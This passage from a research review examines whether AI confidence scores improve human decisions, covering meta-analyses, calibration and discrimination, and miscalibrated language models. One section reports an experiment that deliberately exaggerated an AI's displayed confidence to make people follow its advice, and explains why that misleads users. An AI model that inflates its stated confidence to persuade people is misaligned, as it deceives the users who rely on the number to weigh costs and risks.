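This is positive only when q is below 50%, that is, when the advice is wrong more often than right. In the icing study, q was 25%, so raising the rejection rate by 20 points would remove 15 wrong recommendations per 100 and only 5 right ones. Tatasciore and colleagues cite this difference as a likely reason why McGuirl and Sarter found a benefit and they themselves did not.

When the advice is usually right, doubt can still help if it leads people to find the mistakes. If they checked the same 100 recommendations and rejected 20, of which 15 were wrong, they would gain 10 correct answers overall. Graded alarms seem to have worked this way when operators could check the raw data.

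The students in the vehicle experiment did slightly better than if they had rejected advice at random. On low-confidence missions, they rejected wrong advice 10 percentage points more often than on high-confidence missions, and right advice 4 points more often. Across 50 low-confidence missions, they would gain about 2 correct answers and lose about 1.2. A net gain of less than one mission in 50 would be very hard to detect in the overall results.

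They also had little need of the aid, which was 75% accurate. In 20 practice missions without it, they had chosen correctly 82–84% of the time. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 paper, notes that aids with a reliability below about 70–75% can leave people worse off than no aid. A label might matter more to people who couldn't do the job by themselves. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest another reason why graded alarms looked better in earlier studies: participants had a second task and less time to check the advice.

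People's readiness to agree with an aid can change for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Price describes an experiment by Spain and Bliss (2009) in which people searching for targets trusted an aid more when the instructions called it an expert rather than a novice, though nothing else about the aid differed.

### When the two mistakes have different costs

Counting correct answers treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they rarely are in decisions about precautions. Suppose the 65%-reliable advice is always "no danger", so the danger is real in 35% of cases. If people reject 20 of these recommendations at random, they take 13 needless precautions and prevent 7 losses on average. They give fewer correct answers, but with the road-salting costs of $1,000 per treatment and $6,000 per penalty, they spend $20,000 to prevent $42,000 in penalties.

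If the advice is instead always "act", people who reject 20 of these recommendations at random save the cost of 20 precautions but suffer 13 losses. With the same costs, they save $20,000 and lose $78,000. Low confidence is therefore a good reason to reject advice to do nothing, but not advice to act. A pilot or plant operator who has learned to ignore all low-confidence advice will make serious mistakes when the advice is to act. None of these experiments tested whether operators can learn to treat the two kinds of advice differently.

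### Showing the aid's reasoning

Tatasciore and colleagues also tested whether it helps to show people how the aid reached its recommendation. Each student completed half of the missions with a basic display and half with a fuller one. The fuller display used bar graphs to show the aid's score for each vehicle on time, fuel and visibility, with symbols for the conditions it had taken into account. If the aid had not factored in the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph but still appeared on the map.

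The fuller display improved performance. Students accepted 91% of the right advice with it, compared with 86% with the basic one, and d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15. They also decided faster, found the work easier and trusted the aid more.

But they were hardly better at catching the aid's errors. They rejected 73% of the wrong advice with the fuller display and 72% with the basic one, a difference that was not significant. Most of the benefit came from reducing disuse. Tatasciore and colleagues warn that such displays can also make people rely too much on wrong advice. They cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people who saw more of an aid's reasoning became worse at telling its right advice from its wrong. For severe dangers, an explanation that helps people accept sound warnings could be very valuable, but it is less reassuring as protection against a false all-clear.

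Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt students to check the graphs for mistakes, but they found no sign of this. The fuller display was no more useful to students who saw labels than to those who didn't, and the labels shifted behaviour in much the same way with either display.

Feedback on results can also help people learn when to trust an aid. In the factory inspection task, Wiczorek and Meyer told half of their 80 participants after each decision whether it was right. Feedback increased people's use of the better aid's cues and improved their discrimination with that aid. But people also made some use of the worse aid, which was designed to be less accurate than they were, and feedback did not stop them. Operators who guard against rare disasters also seldom get such prompt feedback.

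### When the useful advice is to hold back

An aid's advice can also improve discrimination directly, if it is good enough. In *Knowing When to Pass*, Elder, Canfield and colleagues (2024) asked people to decide whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games. Some got advice from a highly reliable AI, some from a less reliable one, and some got none. The more reliable AI improved people's accuracy and d′ without changing their general willingness to bet.

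Nearly all of the benefit came from advice not to bet. People with the more reliable AI followed its advice to pass more often, but they were no more likely to follow its advice to bet. In this game, betting was the risky choice and passing the cautious one, whereas in road salting the cautious choice is to act. The pay scheme also encouraged risk-taking, so people may have needed little persuasion to bet. Elder and colleagues recommend that designers work out which kind of advice will have more influence before deciding what an aid should emphasise. People generally undervalued the AI's advice. The experiment varied how good the advice was but not how the AI expressed its confidence, so it can't show whether a confidence signal would have persuaded them to use more of it.

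### Drivers who stopped listening

A driver may have no time to examine an aid's reasoning and may learn to ignore the aid. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports two experiments from 2026 in which young drivers watched short dashcam clips and responded to hazards as quickly as they could. In the first, every clip contained a hazard, and a series of beeps helped the 46 drivers even when it came a little early or late. When the beeps came half a second before the hazard, drivers located the hazard an average of 0.08 seconds after it began, compared with 0.29 seconds when the two began together.

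The second experiment, with 48 drivers, added clips without hazards, so some of the beeps were false alarms. For half of the drivers, the presence or absence of a beep correctly indicated whether a clip had a hazard 80% of the time. For the rest, it was correct 50% of the time, which made the beeps worthless. Neither group found hazards faster or more accurately with beeps than without them.

Drivers heard at least 20 false alarms in one session, while some simulator studies in which drivers tolerated false alarms included eight or fewer. The researchers suspect that people will tolerate only a certain number before they stop listening. The drivers may also not have needed the help, because they were alert, had nothing else to do and located about 93% of the hazards correctly. Warnings could be more useful to someone who is tired or distracted.

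The beeps did not indicate how certain each warning was. In an earlier simulator study of distracted drivers (Lee et al., 2004), graded alerts led to fewer inappropriate responses to unnecessary warnings than single-stage alerts, and drivers trusted them more. Other studies have found that drivers forgive a needless alarm more easily if they can see a plausible reason for it. For example, a warning about a pedestrian who stops at the kerb may damage trust less than a warning about an empty road.

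Some operators would rather not judge an aid's reliability during an emergency. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, pilots gave feedback on two prototypes of an AI aid for choosing where to divert a flight. The first ranked the options, and the second only pointed out information the pilot should know. The pilots insisted that such a system be trustworthy from the start and refused to work out how far to trust it in the middle of an emergency. They seemed to prefer the second prototype, which left the choice to them, but this was a small early study and they had not used either prototype in a real emergency.

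## Do AI confidence scores make human decisions more accurate?

On average, people working with an AI system make better decisions than people working alone, but worse decisions than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Showing the AI's confidence has made no significant difference to this pattern. Confidence scores can still help, but only if they are higher for correct advice than for incorrect advice and the person is more accurate than the AI when the AI's confidence is low.

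### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and people with the AI. To compare tasks with different scoring, the researchers used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

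The shortfall appeared in tasks where people choose from a set of options, as they do when deciding on a precaution. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination of the two beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used an AI that was 73% accurate at two tasks. People classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting all of its answers. One possible reason for the difference is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

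Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in results between experiments that displayed the AI's confidence and those that did not, and they suggest that researchers pay less attention to such displays. But the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The comparison could easily have shown no effect if scores helped in some settings and did nothing or some harm in others.

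Even with better AI, people and AI together still do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 worse than the better of the two. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

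Where the law or ethics requires a person to make the final decision, it may be enough for the aid to make people more accurate than they would be alone. The shortfall still matters because it means people are accepting wrong advice, rejecting right advice, or both.

### Experiments that gave people little chance to learn

A person who sees "80% confident" for the first time cannot know whether to trust the number. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 (14%) included experiments in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice.

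People and AI together did slightly better than whichever did best alone when there was feedback (g = 0.12), and worse when there was none (g = −0.17). Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and the evidence that they differed from each other was tentative. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without), but only 24 results came from experiments with both explanations and feedback.

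The evidence is also correlational. No experiment gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so participants in the experiments with feedback may have done better for some other reason. Berger and colleagues adjusted for the other features in the original analysis, one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. In three experiments for which they had case-by-case data, they also found that participants learned to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

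*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) concludes that the confidence display that best matches an AI's accuracy is not necessarily the one that teaches people most. In the experiment, novices practised judging probabilities with an AI that was about 94% accurate, and then worked without it. The researchers displayed the same AI's confidence in three ways. The finding matters for training, but someone using an aid to make an immediate decision needs an accurate confidence score.

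### When a score can help

Suppose Anna and Ben each identify birds in photographs with the help of an AI. The AI reports high confidence for half of the photographs and identifies 90% of those correctly. It reports low confidence for the other half and identifies 60% correctly. Without the AI, Anna gets 75% right in both halves. Ben gets 75% right in the first half but only 55% in the second, because he, like the AI, makes more mistakes on blurred photographs.

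| Strategy | AI confident | AI unsure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Anna ignores the AI | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Anna follows only confident advice | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Ben ignores the AI | 75% | 55% | 65% |
| Ben follows only confident advice | 90% | 55% | 72.5% |

Without the score, Anna is right 75% of the time whether she always follows the AI or always ignores it. With the score, she can use the AI's answers where it is more accurate and her own elsewhere. Ben does best by always following the AI, so the score doesn't help him. If he overrules the AI when its confidence is low, his accuracy falls by 2.5 percentage points.

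Compared with always following the AI, the change in accuracy from following only confident advice is:

share of low-confidence cases × (person's accuracy in them − AI's accuracy in them)

For Anna this is 50% × (75% − 60%), or 7.5 points. The AI also has to be more accurate than she is when it is confident; otherwise she should ignore it. The important figure is therefore the person's accuracy in the cases where the AI is unsure, which can't be worked out from the overall accuracy of either. Ben's position is probably common, since a case that lacks good evidence is hard for everyone.

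For a precaution, where the two kinds of mistake have different costs, the same comparison applies to average costs instead of accuracy.

### Why the experiments disagree

In an early experiment that fits Ben's situation, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Workers gained five cents for each right answer and lost two for each wrong one. Half of them saw the AI's confidence, phrased as "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

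The scores led people to trust the AI more when it was more likely to be right, even among workers who had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI without seeing its answer. But the scores did not make decisions more accurate overall. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may need knowledge of their own that makes up for the AI's errors.

The participants knew very little that the AI did not. The task was unfamiliar to them, so the researchers prepared them by showing how often people of each age, occupation and so on had high incomes, using the same data that had trained the AI. Some participants also knew a person's marital status when the AI did not, but this was hardly an advantage, because leaving it out had lowered the AI's accuracy only from 84% to 83%. The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit because it had only nine people in each of the eight versions of the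 task.

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, found a benefit from adding uncertainty estimates to AI predictions. They asked 445 people to make 40 predictions each about incomes, credit risks or students' grades, and told them after each one whether they were right. People who saw the AI's prediction did much better than people who didn't. Those who also saw an uncertainty estimate did better still, but this further improvement was smaller and only just statistically significant. A second experiment, with 600 people, found no meaningful difference between four ways of drawing the uncertainty.

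The uncertainty estimates may have helped mainly by leading people to agree with the AI more often, so this result does not show that people used the estimates as Anna would. The AI was right in 76% to 88% of cases, depending on the task. Only 2 of the 150 people who saw just its predictions did better than it, as did 7 of the 148 who also saw the uncertainty estimates. Nearly everyone would have done at least as well by always agreeing with the AI.

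Marusich and colleagues also used the known right answers to make sure their uncertainty estimates were good, which a working system can't do for a new case. Their experiment is therefore better evidence of what good estimates can achieve than of what existing systems provide.

Zhang and colleagues raise a similar problem with an earlier deception-detection experiment by Lai and Tan, in which the AI was 87% accurate and people 51%. Every kind of added information made participants accept more of the AI's predictions, both right and wrong. Accuracy rose because most of the predictions were right.

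Information about uncertainty can be persuasive even when it gives people reason for doubt. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020) asked 190 people to estimate apartment rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with a model's help. Some saw only the model's prediction, and others also saw a curve showing how likely different rents were. People who saw a curve stayed closer to the prediction, whether the curve was narrow, wide or lopsided, and even when it had two peaks and put very little probability on rents near the prediction. The researchers drew the curves by hand and measured agreement rather than accuracy, so the experiment shows that the curves were persuasive but not whether they improved people's estimates. Gaertig and Simmons later found a similar effect for confidence intervals.

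*Why not both?* (2025), a University of Edinburgh study, came closer to testing Anna's situation by varying how sure people were of their own answers. The researchers chose 56 income predictions so that people and the AI were both confident in a quarter of them, both unsure in a quarter, and only one was confident in the rest. More than 100 participants made a prediction, saw the AI's, and could then change their answer. Showing the AI's probability was enough to improve accuracy, mainly when people were unsure and the AI was confident.

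### Separating right answers from wrong

In the bird example, the score helps Anna because the AI is right much more often when it is confident. A score of 75% on every photograph would also be calibrated, but it wouldn't help her.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested how much it matters whether an AI's confidence scores distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. They measured this with AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and an AUC of 1 means they separate them perfectly.

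In one experiment, 110 people watched coloured dots drift down a screen for three seconds and judged which of four colours was the most common. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer before learning the correct one. Each person did this 100 times with one of five AIs.

| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People before advice | People after advice | Best result for someone right 55% of the time |
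|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

The first four AIs were equally accurate, but people's final answers were right 67% of the time when they used the AI with the least informative confidence scores and 78% of the time when they used the one with the most informative scores. The fifth AI was right only 55% of the time, no more often than the participants themselves. People who used it still did significantly better than those who used any of the more accurate AIs with an AUC of 0.89 or less.

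The last column applies Li and Steyvers' formula for an ideal user who has the same 55% chance of being right in every case. This user knows how often the AI is right at each score and accepts its answer whenever that beats 55%. Her accuracy is then:

55% × (share of cases where she keeps her own answer) + (share of cases where she accepts the AI's answer and it is right)

Participants came fairly close to this benchmark. They could beat it, because people have some idea which of their own answers are likely to be wrong. If a participant were only guessing, it wouldn't matter how well the AI's confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because she should accept every answer the AI gives.

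Calibration is easier to repair than discrimination. If an AI displays 95% for answers that are right 80% of the time, its designers can change the label to 80%. Relabelling cannot help if right and wrong answers get the same scores. Users with enough feedback can also learn to correct for poor calibration themselves, although newcomers who take the number at face value cannot.

This helps to explain the disappointing result of Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment with uncrewed vehicles. Its well-calibrated labels had an AUC of only 0.70 (counting ties as half), lower than the 0.76 that barely helped people in the dot experiment.

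Buyers of an AI system need to test separately how accurate it is and how well its confidence scores distinguish its correct answers from its errors, because an accurate system won't necessarily do the second well. Li and Steyvers examined 102 versions of openly available language models on several benchmarks. On one reading comprehension test, the more accurate models usually had more informative confidence scores, but some inaccurate models also had a high AUC. These were older models, so their results are weak evidence about current ones.

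### Fitting the score to the person's own confidence

People weigh an AI's advice against their own confidence, and they often trust themselves too much. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy rose to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answers, although the researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Each extra point of confidence they had reported beforehand cut the odds that they would adopt a conflicting answer by about 42%.

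A confidence score can mislead even a sensible user if it combines badly with what she already believes. Suppose an AI shows the road manager a 20% chance of freezing on half the nights and a 40% chance on the other half. She is worried on half the nights in each group. The table shows how often the road freezes for each combination of score and worry.

| | AI shows 20% | AI shows 40% |
|---|---|---|
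| Manager unworried | 10% | 70% |
| Manager worried | 30% | 10% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since the road freezes on 20% of the nights in the first column and 40% in the second. But when she is most worried and the AI gives its highest estimate, the road hardly ever freezes. This could happen if the AI relies on a sensor that gives faulty readings on clear, still nights, which are the nights that worry her.

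If salt costs $1,000 and the penalty is $6,000, the best plan costs an average of $800 a night, but it leaves the road unsalted on the nights when both warnings are strongest, which no reasonable manager would guess. A manager who salts whenever either she or the AI is worried pays an average of $900, the least she can pay without sometimes responding to stronger warnings with less caution.

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) defined an AI's confidence as aligned with a person's if an event never becomes less likely as either of them grows more confident that it will happen. They proved that perfect alignment, unlike calibration alone, guarantees that at least one best strategy follows the natural rule that more confidence in the danger is never a reason to do less about it.

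Alignment should also make an aid easier to learn to use. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) considered a person who makes T decisions and learns the outcome after each, and measured the total loss from not knowing the best strategy at the start. If the person has H levels of confidence and the AI has B, this loss can be at least of the order of √(H × B × T), whatever learning method the person uses. With perfect alignment, a simple method keeps the loss to the order of √(H × T × log T), which does not depend on B.

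This is because, with alignment, the person needs only one cut-off for each level of her confidence, such as "when I'm unworried, salt if the AI shows more than 30%". With 4 levels for the person and 13 for the AI, she has 4 cut-offs to learn, whereas without alignment she may have to learn the right choice for each of the 52 combinations.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this on records from two earlier studies, one of 703 people playing a card game and one of 471 people doing tasks such as dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. Alignment was imperfect in both, but learning methods that assumed it still had lower losses than one that did not, except in a task about predicting incomes. The learners were computer algorithms using people's recorded answers. The results therefore show that alignment makes the learning problem easier, but it is still unknown whether people then learn faster.

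The theory also assumes that the person sees the outcome whatever she decides. This is true for frost, because a thermometer shows whether the temperature fell below freezing even if she salted. But in many medical decisions, a doctor can see whether a treatment works only if she gives it. Designers can adjust an AI's scores to improve alignment, but they first have to collect confidence ratings from the people who will use the AI.

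### Advice from language models

Chatbots usually give an argument along with their answer, so a reader can judge the argument as well as any confidence signal. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of helping people use such advice. They gave 400 online workers two hard logic questions from the LSAT (the US law school admission test) and two photographs of jars of beans to count. The workers answered each question, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again.

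A comparison group saw the advice alone. A second group saw it with a reminder to verify the information. A third saw it with highlights on words the model had given a low probability as it wrote. A fourth saw only the reasoning and had to work out the final answer themselves.

Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance in cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. They divided the rate at which people followed advice that would have improved their answer by the rate at which they followed advice that would not. A ratio of 1 means people followed good and bad advice at the same rate.

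On the logic questions, only the reminder significantly improved this ratio. Withholding the answer and highlighting both made people better at rejecting bad advice, but people also seemed to reject more good advice. On the jars, nothing improved the ratio. Withholding the answer again helped people reject bad advice, though it took them much longer to use. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

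The reminder's success is surprising because, like any general disclaimer, it couldn't show which answers to doubt. It may have prompted people to reread the question. Each person answered only two questions of each kind, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see all the time.

The highlighting has a different weakness. A language model can give a word a low probability because several other words would do equally well, even if it gives the conclusion a high probability. It can also give every word of a wrong answer a high probability. Villavicencio and colleagues found a similar problem with medical questions, where highlighting made people agree more with both right and wrong answers.

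People got 36% of the logic questions right alone and 46% after advice, but they would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's. The researchers deliberately made half of the logic advice wrong, so these figures show how people handle bad advice, not how often a current chatbot gives it.

### Did people have enough information to decide well?

Flaws in the experiments may explain some of these disappointing results. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if a perfectly rational person could have found a better one with the same information. That person would need to know how common each outcome is, how the display relates to the outcomes, and how the researchers will score each choice.

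Their example is an experiment in which people see a weather forecast and decide whether to take an umbrella. Like LeClerc, they would judge each choice by its expected score rather than by the weather that followed, but they add that participants must know how choices are scored. Otherwise, one person may be trying to stay dry and another to avoid carrying an umbrella, so comparing their choices would mean little.

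Hullman and colleagues applied this standard to 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of these, 39 concluded that people's decisions were flawed in some way, but only 10 of the 39 had given participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment. Anna would also lack information if her screen showed "low confidence" and nobody had told her that this meant 60%. She would also need some idea of her own accuracy on such photographs. Without both, she couldn't work out whether to overrule the AI, so a poor choice wouldn't be evidence of bias.

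The objection does not account for every confidence display that failed to help. The students in Tatasciore and colleagues' study knew what the labels meant and got regular feedback, yet gained nothing from the labels. The students in LeClerc's study also had all the information they needed, but still salted the roads too rarely.

Real users may also know as little as the participants did. A hospital or road company that installs an AI that shows a percentage without explaining it creates the same problem that Hullman and colleagues found in the laboratory. An experiment that withholds the explanation can't show that people are irrational, but it may predict quite well what will happen in these workplaces.

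## What happens when the stated confidence is wrong?

Anyone who takes a stated probability at face value also accepts its errors. Suppose the road manager's screen shows a 10% chance of freezing when the true chance is 25%. She leaves the road bare to save the $1,000 on salt, but the bare road costs $1,500 on average, so the error costs her an average of $500 a night.

She can't see from the screen that the estimate is wrong. An aid that also offers advice will usually compute it from the same 10%, so "no need to salt" looks like confirmation. She could detect the error from her own records, but only slowly. Over 20 such nights she would expect two freezes and see about five, but even if the 10% were correct, she would see five or more about 4% of the time. By then the error would have cost her about $10,000.

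The cost of a wrong estimate depends less on the size of the error than on whether the stated and true chances fall on opposite sides of her 16.7% threshold. If the screen shows 25% when the true chance is 60%, the estimate is off by 35 points, but she loses nothing because salting is the right choice at either number. If it shows 25% when the true chance is 10%, she salts and wastes $400 on average.

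### Confident and wrong, unsure and right

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to misleading confidence by scripting the answers of a simulated AI. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone were right about 26% of the time.

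Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles where the confidence label matched the answer (high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one), but by only 2 points on the seven where the label was misleading. The other five puzzles had medium confidence.

The researchers used odds ratios to measure two kinds of mistake. A ratio above 1 means the mistake was more common than the correct response.

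| Mistake | Label matched the answer | Label was misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one (automation bias) | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Keeping a wrong answer when the AI's was right (conservatism bias) | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Conservatism bias, a form of disuse, was the larger problem here. When the AI gave a right answer with low confidence, people mostly kept their own wrong answer. They might also disregard a sound warning if it came with a low confidence score.

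People tended to follow confident advice and ignore unconfident advice, whether it was right or wrong. This is a simpler explanation of Fregosi and colleagues' figures than their suggestion that people may have sensed when a label didn't fit. When the AI was wrong, the misleading labels were exactly the high-confidence ones, so the automation bias figure for high confidence is also 0.46.

The experiment also called single answers "calibrated" when their confidence matched whether they were right. In the usual sense, a perfectly calibrated aid is still wrong one time in ten when it shows 90%, and no real aid can guarantee high confidence only when it is right. The 20-point gain therefore shows the value of almost perfect discrimination between right and wrong answers, rather than of calibration. Some of the gap may come from the puzzles, since everyone saw the same labels on the same puzzles.

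### Whether people notice, and whether telling them helps

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a more realistic kind of error. Participants identified which of three American cities a photograph showed, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 10 photographs and then judged 30 more.

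In the first experiment, 126 people got no information about the AI's accuracy. In the second, the researchers told another 126 people whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback on the practice photographs.

| Average confidence shown | Recognised the error, not told | Recognised the error, told | Gain in accuracy, not told | Gain in accuracy, told |
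|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 76% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (correct) | no error | no error | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 74% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

An average error of 10 points in the stated confidence, in either direction, removed about two-fifths of the benefit of the advice. Few people noticed the error without help. When the stated confidence was too high, people adopted wrong advice 41% of the time, up from 28%. When it was too low, they rejected right advice 83% of the time, up from 73%.

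Telling people that the AI was overconfident cut their use of wrong advice from 41% to 32% but raised their rejection of right advice from 73% to 80%. Their accuracy did not improve significantly. They trusted the AI's answers less, although these were as accurate as before. People who learned that their AI was underconfident also trusted it less, even though they had reason to follow it more often.

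The wording of the message may be part of the problem. It gave the direction of the error and an example in which confidence and accuracy differed by 20 points, twice the real gap. Participants knew the score was wrong but not what the correct score was. A road manager who hears only that her aid "tends to underestimate the danger" faces the same difficulty, because she can't tell whether a stated 10% should be 12% or 25%. Li and colleagues conclude that the real remedy is to correct the score, though they still want users to know when a score is unreliable.

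### Exaggerating on purpose

A wrong confidence estimate can also improve decisions if it pushes people towards advice that is better than their own judgement. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) deliberately tried this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They first recorded how people used advice when dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and judging incomes. The advice was right about 80% of the time and people working alone were right 64–73% of the time, but people changed their responses in only about half of cases.

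The researchers trained a model to predict these responses and used it to work out how much to exaggerate the displayed confidence. Their formula never changed which answer the AI recommended. It mainly set a minimum for the displayed confidence, so even low-confidence recommendations appeared fairly certain.

New participants then received either the honest or the exaggerated scores. The exaggerated scores improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, they added 5.2 points across two of the tasks. The gain was 8.5 points for paintings, where the advice was right 90% of the time, and 1.7 points for cities, where it was right 87% of the time.

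Li and colleagues also used city photographs and found that overconfidence did harm. The quality of the advice may explain the difference. Their AI was right 70% of the time and people alone 65%, so people had little to gain from following it more often.

Exaggerating confidence can mislead users. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge this and write that their methods are not suitable for practical use. They did not test experts, or how people respond as they get used to an AI. Li and colleagues' results suggest that users who discover the exaggeration may lose trust in the answers as well as in the stated confidence.

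Exaggerated confidence is especially dangerous in decisions about precautions, because the user needs the number to compare costs. Suppose an aid estimates a 70% chance that the road won't freeze but displays 90% to be more persuasive. The manager concludes that the chance of freezing is 10% when it is 30%, and leaves the road unsalted at an average cost of $1,800 instead of paying $1,000 for salt. The designers could choose a formula that exaggerates the danger instead, but then she would pay for needless salt and still not know the true risk.

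### Where the errors come from

Most miscalibration is accidental. It often occurs because conditions have changed since the designers last checked the aid. A model tuned on airport temperatures may understate the danger on a road in a cold valley. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that language models assess their own answers less reliably when conditions change. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration may transfer poorly to specialised fields and that a supplier's update can alter it. An aid that a hospital tests in spring may therefore be calibrated differently by autumn.

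Wrong estimates are hard to detect for rare events because there are few cases to check them against. Suppose a precaution is worth taking once the chance of disaster reaches 2%, and an aid shows 1% when the true chance is 3%. Fifty such cases would pass without a disaster about 22% of the time, so that result would be weak evidence that the 1% is right. Collecting more cases takes time, and conditions may change in the meantime.

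The way companies train language models can also make the models' stated confidence less reliable. After learning to predict text, a model usually goes through instruction tuning and related training, which teach it to follow requests and give answers that people like. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, describe earlier findings that this stage can damage calibration, because the programs that score answers during training tend to favour high confidence. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research that traces this tendency to people's own preference for answers that sound certain.

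That account is incomplete. Terranova and colleagues found that after instruction tuning, models' internal probabilities were less well calibrated, but the confidence they expressed in words or numbers was better calibrated.

### How researchers measure calibration

The usual method is to sort predictions into bins by stated probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average prediction in each bin with what happened. Expected calibration error combines the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

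expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin × |average stated probability − actual frequency|)

This average can hide the mistakes that matter most. The table shows an invented record of 1,000 nights (five winters of 200 nights each).

| Chance of freezing shown | Nights | Freezes | Actual frequency | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9 | 1% | 0 |
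| 10% | 40 | 10 | 25% | 0.6 points |
| 60% | 60 | 36 | 60% | 0 |

The manager wrongly leaves the road unsalted on all 40 nights in the middle row, at an average loss of $500 a night, or $20,000 in total, even though the expected calibration error is only 0.6 percentage points. The 900 easy nights lower the calibration error without helping her, since any reasonable forecast would have led her not to salt.

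Errors can also cancel out within a bin. Suppose an aid shows a 10% chance of freezing for many stretches of road, and a quarter of them are bridges. If the bridges freeze 25% of the time and the rest 5%, the average is 10%. The aid then looks perfectly calibrated, but the manager leaves every bridge unsalted when it needs treatment.

The result also depends on how researchers choose the bins, so many prefer the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average, while someone who is right 60% of the time but always claims 95% scores about 0.36.

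The Brier score depends on both accuracy and calibration, so it doesn't measure either alone. It also averages over all cases, so correcting the 40 bad forecasts in the invented record would improve it only from 0.0317 to 0.0308. A buyer who wants to know whether an aid is safe should ask for results near the threshold for action, reported separately for the places or patients most at risk and in terms of the consequences of the errors.

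### The confidence that language models state

Language models will give their confidence as a percentage if asked, and several studies from 2026 compare these percentages with the models' accuracy. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on six sets of questions. Their average stated confidence was 88%, and 79% of their answers were right.

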